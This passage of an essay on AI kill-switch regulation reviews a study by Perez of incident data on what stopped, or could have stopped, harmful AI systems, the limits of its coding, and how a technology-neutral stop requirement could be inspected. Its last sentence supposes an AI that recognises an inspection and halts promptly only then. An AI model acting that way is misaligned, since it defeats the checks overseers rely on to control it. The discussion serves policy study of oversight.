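If these figures are roughly right, a general law that specifies who may order a stop could achieve a good deal for ordinary AI tools, because a way to stop them usually exists. Robots and agents more often lack one, so a law would also have to require someone to build it, and the builder would need to know how the system works.

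The coding has serious limits. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents about what had stopped the system, and in only 60 per cent about what could have stopped it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, those rates correspond to 0.46 and 0.32. Agreement also did not guarantee accuracy. Perez checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

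One of his rules also favours the legal explanation, because it automatically classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority. Someone who thinks the real problem is that no technology can reliably screen out such content would class many of these cases as technical.

The evidence about agents is thin, with only 35 incidents. The 30 with missing technical means involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance. Among the physical harms, 18 of the 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

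Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents. That is not the rate at which people fail to stop AI in general, because the database collects reports of things that went wrong and is unlikely to include cases where an operator halted a system before it did damage.

### Whether a rule for every AI can be tested

AI changes quickly, so a law that prescribed the working parts of a switch for today's language models might not suit their successors. A technology-neutral law can instead describe the result it requires. In 1893, for example, the US Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver of a train "can control its speed". An inspector could check that on any train, regardless of who had made the brakes.

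The objection is that "a halt in a safe state" is much harder to check than a train's speed. Perez criticizes the EU's AI Act for not specifying what a safe state is, how to reach one, or who may stop a system and when. Suppose a trading agent halts while it still holds a large position in a falling market. One inspector might call that safe because the agent has stopped trading, while another might call it dangerous because nobody is managing the position. The developer could not have known beforehand which inspector would assess the agent.

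This is a good objection to the wording of Article 14, but a neutral rule can still be specific. California's 96-hour limit for revoking a licence applies to any kind of model, and checking compliance only requires measuring the time. Lawmakers could set a similar test for kill switches. Each company would declare its system's safe state and stopping time, which depend on the architecture. An inspector could then trigger the stop without warning and check whether the system reaches that state in the declared time.

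Regulators for particular industries could set the time limits to keep companies from choosing easy ones, since these regulators know how long a bank or a water supply can safely be without a system. Even with a well-chosen limit, an AI that can recognise an inspection might stop promptly during one but not in an emergency.
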